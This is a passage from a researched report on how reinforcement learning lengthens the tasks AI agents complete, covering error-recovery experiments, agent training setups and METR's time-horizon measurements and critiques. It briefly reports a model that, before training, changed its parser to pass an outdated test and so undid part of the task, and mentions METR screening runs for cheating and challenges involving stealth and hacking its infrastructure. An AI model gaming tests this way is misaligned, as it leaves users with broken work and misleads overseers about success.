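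The RL-trained models solved more tasks than their starting models at every number of attempts up to 128. This is stronger evidence of new abilities than five extra questions, because the result held across environments, in two other model families, with three RL algorithms, and on Terminal-Bench's more realistic tasks.

To compare individual decisions by the two 4-billion-parameter models, Zhu and colleagues collected situations from the middle of attempts, half from each model. For each situation, they gave both models the same history and sampled 16 next actions from each. In FrozenLake, they could calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They then repeated the comparison in situations where they had just inserted an error.

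| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the RL-trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations after an inserted error where it chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success when continuing from an error, before RL | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success when continuing from an error, after RL | 38.5% | 51.3% |

RL made the agent better at finishing tasks without improving its ordinary steps. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage appeared after errors and late in an attempt, when there is usually more to correct.

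Zhu and colleagues describe the inserted errors as stand-ins for real ones. In FrozenLake they were random moves away from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT a smaller model edited the program so that it passed fewer tests. The team also collected 191 attempts in which one of the models had made a faulty tool call in BFCL, and had both models take the next action. The RL-trained model corrected the fault 41.4% of the time and the starting model 27.2%. This makes it more likely that the finding applies to agents' own mistakes, at least when the environment shows that something went wrong.

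The theory of imitation learning would predict this, since RL trains the model in the situations that its own errors create. The result also supports the idea that recovery depends more on dedicated training than tool use does. But the starting models could already recover sometimes, so RL strengthened this ability rather than creating it. The results don't separate recovery from keeping to a goal, because an agent that continues successfully after an error has done both.

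Recovery takes extra turns, so RL should help less when turns are scarce. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by changing the turn limit. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model solved a task at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit.

| Environment and full turn limit | Quarter of the turns, before RL | Quarter of the turns, after RL | All turns, before RL | All turns, after RL |
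|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL, 24 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, the benefit of RL disappeared in all four environments. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but the agents also failed many that were possible. An agent that works on a production database, where it can't undo a bad command, might therefore gain little from this kind of training, or even become less safe.

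Single steps probably got worse because an attempt earned the same reward whether the program passed its tests on the first submission or the tenth, so nothing in the training favoured getting it right early. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, the agent beat the starting model in all four environments when limited to a quarter of the turns, and it kept its gains at the full limit. Its single steps improved too. An algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps also improved ordinary moves in FrozenLake, but not reliably in DeepCoder-MT, where the same situation seldom recurs and the algorithm has less to compare.

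### How a model can know every step and still fail

Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models give to each other's work to try to explain why the starting model can't match the trained model with enough attempts, even if its steps are about as good. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model gave the trained model's actions only a slightly higher average negative log-likelihood than its own, 12.2 against 10.3. The gap was much larger over a whole successful attempt by the trained model. The trained model gave the complete record a log-probability about 228 higher than the starting model did, a probability ratio of about $e^{228}$.

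Small differences at each step multiply into a huge difference over the whole attempt. Suppose a task has 40 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the starting model takes the right step with probability 0.7. Its chance of completing the task is

$$0.7^{40} \approx 0.00000064$$

or about once in 1.6 million tries. A researcher who allows 128 attempts will almost certainly record the task as one that the model can't do, even though the model prefers the right step at every point. If training raises the probability of the right step to 0.95, the model will complete the task 13% of the time.

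Both sides are right about this model. The ability is already there, in that the model can do every step, but it still needs training because no practical number of attempts would produce the finished task. The pass@k test would show a lasting gap, which counts as evidence for dedicated training. But getting from 0.7 to 0.95 might take only a little training, as elicitation predicts. To decide between the two, researchers would need to measure how much training it takes to close the gap, as well as whether there is one.

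In this example, an agent could even succeed without any training. If the right step is always the model's most likely choice, a scaffold that always takes that choice will complete all 40 steps. Real models aren't so consistent, but the example shows why random sampling, which researchers control with a setting called temperature, can affect these comparisons. Zhai and colleagues tested all their models at one temperature and list testing at several temperatures as one of the most important remaining checks. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's, and it still fell behind the base model when given many attempts.

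Zhu and colleagues' agents got better at recovering from errors, not at ordinary steps as the model in the example did. Recovery can have the same effect. If the agent still takes the right step with probability 0.7 but repairs nine errors in ten, it completes the 40 steps 30% of the time. It will make about 12 errors and need at least one extra turn to repair each, so a limit of 40 turns would remove most of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern under tight limits.

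The likelihood figures are weaker evidence than the tests of recovery. The comparison of single steps covers only the actions, while the comparison of whole attempts also includes the reasoning the model wrote before each action, so part of the gap may come from how the trained model words its thoughts. The difference between the two models' attempts was still about 186 after the researchers matched them for length, so length doesn't explain it. But an agent can usually complete a task in many ways, so a very low probability for one attempt doesn't mean that the starting model has almost no chance of success.

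### Making long attempts trainable

The same arithmetic creates a problem for RL itself, which can only reward successes that occur. Zhu and colleagues mainly used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each task and compares them. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, the algorithm gives it the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers this as an explanation for Yue and colleagues' results. The problems just beyond a model's reach are the ones that could teach it most, but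 they produce no successful attempts to learn from. Its remedy is a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that the model can build up to the hard ones.

In the 40-step example, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time would succeed at least once in about one of every 98,000 groups of 16 attempts. If earlier training had raised that rate to 90%, about one group in five would contain a success. A modest improvement in the starting model can therefore determine whether RL on a long task works. This may be one reason developers do mid-training before RL.

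Another approach is to start with short attempts and lengthen them during training. *AgentGym-RL* trains agents in five environments, including web navigation and a text simulation of science experiments. It first trained a Qwen2.5 model for web search with a limit of ten turns per attempt. The reward rose at first, but the agent began to repeat itself and training often collapsed. With a limit of five turns, training was stable but the score levelled off early. *AgentGym-RL* then raised the limit from five turns to eight and then ten, with 100 training steps between increases. This agent scored 38.3% on the search tests, compared with 34.0% for RL without the increases. Other schedules gave between 36.8% and 39.1%, so the exact schedule mattered little.

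Even the untrained agent answered some questions, so a lack of successes was probably not the main problem here. With a single reward at the end, RL also reinforces every useless action in a successful attempt, and longer attempts leave room for more of them. Starting with few turns gives the agent practice at solving tasks directly before it has room for many useless actions.

The gains over the starting model were much larger. Across the five environments, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 61.8%, about 34 points more than before training. A model from the same family with ten times as many parameters, prompted but not trained in these environments, averaged 42.8%. A tenfold increase in size therefore didn't make up for the lack of training on these tasks, though this doesn't show that RL is better than size in general.

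In the science simulation, RL raised the success rate from 1.5% to 50.5%. The agent trained in stages solved more of these tasks with two attempts at each than any of the compared models, including one with 235 billion parameters, solved with 64 attempts. Better reliability alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. But some of it may come from the agent having learned the simulation's commands and rules in training, while the prompted models had to work them out during the test. The gains were smaller in web navigation and search, where the feedback is less clear. In examples from web navigation, the untrained agent repeatedly clicked on something that did nothing, while the trained one backed out and finished the task, which fits Zhu and colleagues' findings on recovery.

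Earlier open projects had usually limited search agents to ten turns or fewer. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) let their agent, ASearcher, take up to 128 actions per attempt. During training, some attempts used more than 100 tool calls and 400,000 tokens. Attempts this long vary greatly in length, and most training systems wait for the longest to finish before updating the model. ASearcher's system keeps updating the model while long attempts continue.

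Training the agent also required questions hard enough to need long searches. A language model made them by taking simple questions and hiding their details. For example, one simple question asked when Michael P. Hein was born. The model replaced his name with a description of a county official who had let a historic mountain railway keep running, so the agent had to work out who the official was before it could answer.

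RL raised the average score of an agent built on QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, by 15.0 points to 58.7% on GAIA and by 22.4 points to 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch, another test of web research. In *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a later account of the project, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) emphasise that they used no commercial model to provide demonstrations or tools. So the agent didn't learn its search strategies by copying a stronger agent's records, unlike many of the models trained with SFT. But the average scores can't show whether it solved new questions or became more reliable on ones it could already sometimes solve.

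On one GAIA question, QwQ-32B in a scaffold, without agentic training, made many tool calls and found the right articles, but it missed the key fact and didn't correct its earlier wrong conclusion. After RL, ASearcher listed the possible answers, found the right one and spent several more turns checking it. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that QwQ could already use tools in sequence and that RL mainly added the checking.

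Gao and colleagues also chose questions by success rate. They started with 304,000 existing questions and had a model they had already trained with RL answer each one 16 times. They kept only the 16,000 questions that the model answered correctly between one and seven times and needed more than one search to answer. So even an agent built for very long attempts learned from existing questions that a similar model could already solve at least occasionally.

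ASearcher trained its agent with far longer attempts than those that made the AgentGym-RL agent unstable. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the two projects used different software, data and tools, but ASearcher also started from a much larger model that could already reason at length, which may have helped. A stronger starting model finishes more long attempts, so RL has more successful ones to reinforce.

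Men and colleagues studied this dependence in their invented planning worlds, where they controlled everything the model had learned before RL. RL was unnecessary when pretraining had already taught the model to plan well, and effective when pretraining had taught it part of what it needed. RL could not help when tasks were too long or the training examples too poor, but on-policy distillation sometimes could. In this method, the student model makes its own attempts, as in RL, but a teacher model shows what it would have written at each token. The student therefore gets useful feedback even when every attempt fails, much as in DAgger. The method needs a teacher that can already do the task. When the teacher relied on recipes the student had never seen, the training damaged what the student knew without reliably teaching it the new recipes.

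## How the length of tasks models complete has grown, and why

Researchers outside the large AI companies can run controlled training experiments only on fairly small models. To study the strongest agents, they have to compare what finished models can do. The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete.

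### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that software can score. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

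METR turns such tasks into a time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.
2. METR picks a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time.
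3. Software flags runs in which the model may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

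$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/b}$. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and $b = 0.86$ therefore has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This ratio is close to the typical one in the 2025 data, roughly a fifth.

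The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it.

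### From four minutes to a working week

The length of tasks models complete has grown from minutes to many hours in three years. The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
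|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

These estimates don't all use the same tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and revised its earlier results, which is probably why Lee gives about three hours for GPT-5.

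The more recent figures are also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's horizon, and the suite had fewer and fewer tasks that the strongest models failed. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The larger suite has 31, which narrowed the intervals, but Opus 4.6 could complete some of the hardest ones.

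When models can complete nearly all the tasks in a suite, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

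Some agents had already gone well past that limit on particular projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but were better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. These projects had unusually clear specifications, so they don't show that the same agents could do most tasks of that length. The researcher also doubted that METR could build enough long software tasks to keep up with the models through 2026.

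Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's November update to its measurements added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including tests of judgement on which models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Timing several experts on tasks that last weeks would be very expensive, so the lengths given for the longest tasks probably depend more on judgement than those for the shortest.

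*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. At the latest pace, models would go from a working week to a working month in about seven months, reaching it around the middle of 2027.

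### Why reliable success comes at much shorter lengths

Under Ord's original model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The measured ratios are much lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the 80% horizon for GPT-5, and The Decoder gives it for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
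|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min |

Zhao argues that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that agents become steadier as a task goes on. The differences are large. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its 50% horizon. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64.

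Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a constant hazard with a half-life of 100 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 81% of 70-minute tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks, with nearly all of the 12-hour successes in the easier half. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost exactly these success rates, even though the hypothetical agent's hazard never changes during a task. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that a short 80% horizon needn't mean that an agent is bad at getting started or at recovering.

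The way METR fits its curve may add to the gap. The curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and as METR (2026) points out, this can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon similar to that of older models.

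The gap was smaller for Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, a constant hazard would put its 80% horizon at just over five hours. But METR's measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, so the true gap could be much larger.

A model always completes some tasks and never completes others of equal length. Knowing how the two groups differ would help explain where long-horizon competence comes from. If the tasks it completes resembled those in its agentic training, that would be evidence for dedicated training. If they mostly required knowledge that is common in pretraining text, emergence or elicitation would be more likely. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers don't train on them, which also makes it hard for others to check how the groups differ.

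### Objections to the chart

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace a large share of knowledge workers. One objection is that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Another is that the tasks are contrived, since software can score the results, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

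An agent that makes many errors and repairs them gets full credit on METR's tasks as long as it finishes within the limits. RL improved this kind of recovery in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, so some of the growth in time horizons may come from better recovery and not carry over to work where mistakes are permanent.

Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged most of these differences and tried to measure their effect. They rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the cleaner half. The exponential trend also appeared on SWE-bench Verified, with a shorter doubling time. In later work, METR found similar trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely.

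In a reply on Transformer, the news site that published the essay, Witkin calls these other trends poor support because they share the weaknesses of the first: many of the human completion times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and AI companies train heavily for all of these tests. If Witkin is right about the training, the growth on those tasks is still real, but the agreement between fields is weaker evidence for a general ability to do long tasks, since developers could have produced it by training for each field separately.

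Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That similarity offers limited reassurance, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Results inside companies are also less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

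The human times are another possible source of error. METR treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts, although in the 2025 data people succeeded in 95% of attempts at the shortest tasks but only 51% at the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 or 28 hours.

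The doubling time hardly moved, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level of the trend and leaves its slope alone. If the horizon at time $d$ is

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/D}$$

then the error changes $h_0$ but not the doubling time $D$. An error that grows with the length of the task would change $D$. ErnestScribbler could not test one such error, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. They would have finished sooner than the usual testers, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

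The past trend is thus much better established than any single horizon estimate, but how it will continue is less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the measurements up to early 2026. The curves fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

### Whether growth sped up with reinforcement learning

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. Results from later models support this. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. Using the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, which is still shorter than before o1. The change came at about the time that developers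 began using RL to train models to reason at length, as OpenAI first did with o1.

Some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others, but this can't explain why growth was faster after o1. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rises with length between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of this easy stretch lies between GPT-4 and o1, when growth was slower, so if anything the unevenness hides part of the acceleration.

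*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, looks for an acceleration in four measures of AI progress: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks. It compares eight types of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to results up to a cut-off date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

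Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models that reason at length and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in one sudden break.

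The acceleration in mathematics suggests that agentic training was not the whole cause. Mathematics benchmarks mostly consist of single problems that a model can solve without working in an environment over many steps. RL on reasoning, or more reasoning before each answer, would raise scores on both these benchmarks and METR's tasks.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL may not have focused on such conditions. If so, the speed-up depends on training that resembles the benchmark, which supports the view that long-horizon competence needs dedicated training. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that sped up also concentrate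 on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and RL is easiest to apply.

### A slowdown that hasn't arrived

If RL caused the faster growth, growth should slow once developers can no longer scale up RL so quickly. In early 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. One forecast made then was for growth to slow to the old seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, when RL would take up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

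Developers can scale RL much faster than their total training compute while RL is a small share of it, but that can't last. If RL uses 1% of a developer's training compute, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%. If RL already uses half, ten times as much requires 5.5 times the total. By the forecast's estimate, two years of the faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

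By November 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown, since the doubling time of 3.6 months was almost the same as the one the forecast started from. Beam's training also shows that RL was no longer a small expense for every developer. The forecast could still prove right, because it allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, and a trend fitted to many models changes slowly when only the latest few differ. So far, though, the evidence counts against the idea that the fast growth was a brief effect of RL budgets catching up.

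Growth may also have continued because AI now does part of the work of AI research, which could speed up work on every ingredient of the next model, including pretraining. Naam reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found the company's capability index rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

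### Why coinciding dates can't settle the cause

Even a clear break in late 2024 would not show that RL caused it, because several other things changed at about the same time. Epoch AI names two, the text that models write while reasoning and the greater computing power developers use to run them. Developers were also enlarging pretraining runs and, by 2026, adding selected code and agent records to mid-training.

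METR's procedure includes all of these changes by design, because METR tries to measure the best each model can do. It picks a suitable scaffold and checks whether the model had enough tokens. A newer model may therefore gain from a better scaffold as well as from its training. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to such additions, including code interpreters and programs that check results, rather than to larger models. Scaffolds made a large difference in NVIDIA's experiments, but a scaffold that works well with today's models might do little for GPT-4, as AutoGPT's failures suggest.

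The causes generally multiply each other's effects, so there may be no correct way to say how much each contributed. More inference compute helps only a model that can keep making progress while it reasons, which seems to take RL, and RL needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes. If removing any one of the three would undo most of the gain, each can look like the main cause.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. RL also improved recovery from mistakes in Zhu and colleagues' smaller models. That doesn't show that RL caused the improvements Kwa and colleagues found, because the models they compared also differed in size and data.

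Researchers would have to change these causes one at a time to separate their effects. They could measure the contribution of scaffolds by running GPT-4 in a current one, and that of inference compute by limiting a new model to as many tokens as o1 used. Developers could separate RL from scale by measuring time horizons at several checkpoints of one RL run, since the pretrained model stays the same. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 is a rough substitute for that experiment, and in that comparison more pretraining helped less than RL did.

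### Time horizon and general capability

Comparing models' horizons with their general capability, instead of their release dates, helps test whether horizon simply reflects that capability. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, for the models METR has tested, five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so by this rule GPT-5's horizon would be four doublings longer, or about 16 times as long.

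Analysts already use the relationship to estimate horizons that METR's tasks can't measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applied it to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Reports of METR's November update gave a similar horizon of a working week.

If horizon follows general capability closely, that would be consistent with emergence, elicitation and dedicated training. Emergence offers a simple explanation, which is that long tasks need only the knowledge and reasoning that raise scores on other tests. Under elicitation, the relationship would also be close once every model had received the small amount of agentic training it needs. If dedicated training is necessary, the relationship could still arise because developers with large budgets tend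 to spend more on everything, including agentic training. To the extent that the index includes tests of coding and tool use, some of the relationship is also true by construction. And because both measures rise from year to year, they would correlate to some degree even if neither influenced the other.

Departures from the line are therefore more informative. If dedicated training is necessary, a model with unusually heavy agentic training should have a longer horizon than others with the same general score, and a model trained mainly to answer questions should have a shorter one. If the elicitation view is right, only models with almost no agentic training should fall far below the line, and training beyond an initial amount should help little. If the emergence view is right, departures should be unrelated to agentic training.

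For single models, METR's measurements are too noisy for this test. The original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 covered an 11-fold range, or about three and a half doublings. If the rule of thumb also holds at 50% success, that equals about 17 points on the index, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, stood out on METR's chart, but Marcus points out that it was not far off the trend on the Epoch index. Anthropic may have trained it especially well for long software tasks, but the difference could equally be measurement error, since the model's horizon was at the limit of what METR could measure.

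Combining results from many agent benchmarks would reduce noise. Statisticians could then look for a second factor, a consistent tendency of some models to do better or worse at agent tasks than their general scores predict. Finding one would show that competence at long tasks is partly separate from general capability. It would be evidence for dedicated training only if the models that scored high on it had also received more agentic training, and developers seldom publish how much of it they do. A developer's choice of scaffold, or a focus on code in pretraining, could produce the same pattern.

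## Tests on long tasks unlike those used in training

The tests behind METR's chart are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which developers also train agents on. Tests on other kinds of work can show how general the resulting competence is. If RL on code also makes a model more reliable at office tasks or games, the model has either learned a general way of working from RL or strengthened one it had already learned from prediction. If the gains are limited to code, each kind of work may need its own training, and work that is hard to score may improve much more slowly.

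### Training on one kind of work and testing on another

The most direct test is to leave one kind of work out of training and see whether the agent gets better at it anyway. Surge AI, which sells training data, used RL to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba, on long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. None of the 27 task categories was software development, but the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 percentage points.

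One SWE-Bench Pro task is to write a parser that decodes escaped characters but keeps control characters such as line breaks. Before the training, the model wrote a parser that kept them. It then ran an old test that required a line break to be removed, and changed the parser to pass, which undid part of the task. After the training, the model recognised that the test was out of date. Before the training, it had also made a similar mistake on an office task, planning a student's courses. It noted that a first-year statistics course was not allowed, then chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester.

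Surge AI concludes that the model learned to form the right goals, keep them stable and check its progress against them. Surge AI's statistics on the coding runs fit this account. The trained model read about as much of each repository as before but repeated itself less, made smaller changes, and ran tests earlier and more often.

The company has an interest in showing that its data has broad effects. It picked examples that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so we can't tell from them how often training made performance worse. The starting model could already write code, and the office tasks may have helped it use that knowledge more reliably, which would be close to elicitation. Giving another copy of the starting model the same amount of RL on single-turn mathematics would show whether the gain came from practice at long tasks or from RL in general.

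*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), an academic study, trained agents with RL in some text environments and tested them in others. Similarity between the environments mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with simulated science experiments than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld is more realistic. Agents transferred better from environments that gave them more information to sort through and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment also improved transfer.

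SFT or mid-training before RL helped the model keep its existing abilities during RL, but weakened transfer to kinds of work missing from that earlier data. Having the model reason step by step during RL helped preserve its performance on other tasks, even when it didn't improve results on the tasks it was trained on.

Both studies suggest that varied and demanding practice can teach habits that carry over to other tasks. A lack of variety may also explain why *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle* reported lower scores on other tests after agentic post-training on code. A shortcut that suits one tool works repeatedly in a narrow set of tasks but seldom helps across 27 categories. But all of these experiments used tasks that software can score, so they provide little evidence about work where nobody can quickly tell whether the agent did well.

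### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on long tasks unlike those used in training. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

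Press accounts disagree about how useful the designs were. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. Faisal writes only that none was good enough for METR to use, though such a design could still be a helpful draft. METR's own ratings are the better guide, and they show that the designs improved clearly within a year but were still marginal.

In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading and scoring an argument presumably takes far fewer steps than building software, so task length probably explains little of the shortfall. A model that fails a long research project may therefore keep to its goal and recover from its errors, but choose the wrong thing to work on. Faisal notes that METR had too few judgement tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

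METR had seen a similar contrast in the spring, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). The report describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or predicting an adversary's actions. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

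This is the pattern we would expect if long-horizon competence needs dedicated training. Software can easily check a copied program by comparing its behavior with the original's, and RL works well on tasks that software can check. Pretraining text contains huge numbers of arguments and criticisms of them, so if predicting that text were enough, scoring arguments should be one of the easier tasks for a language model. A defender of emergence could reply that people in the text often disagree about which arguments are good, so a model could predict it well without acquiring the standards that METR's scorers used.

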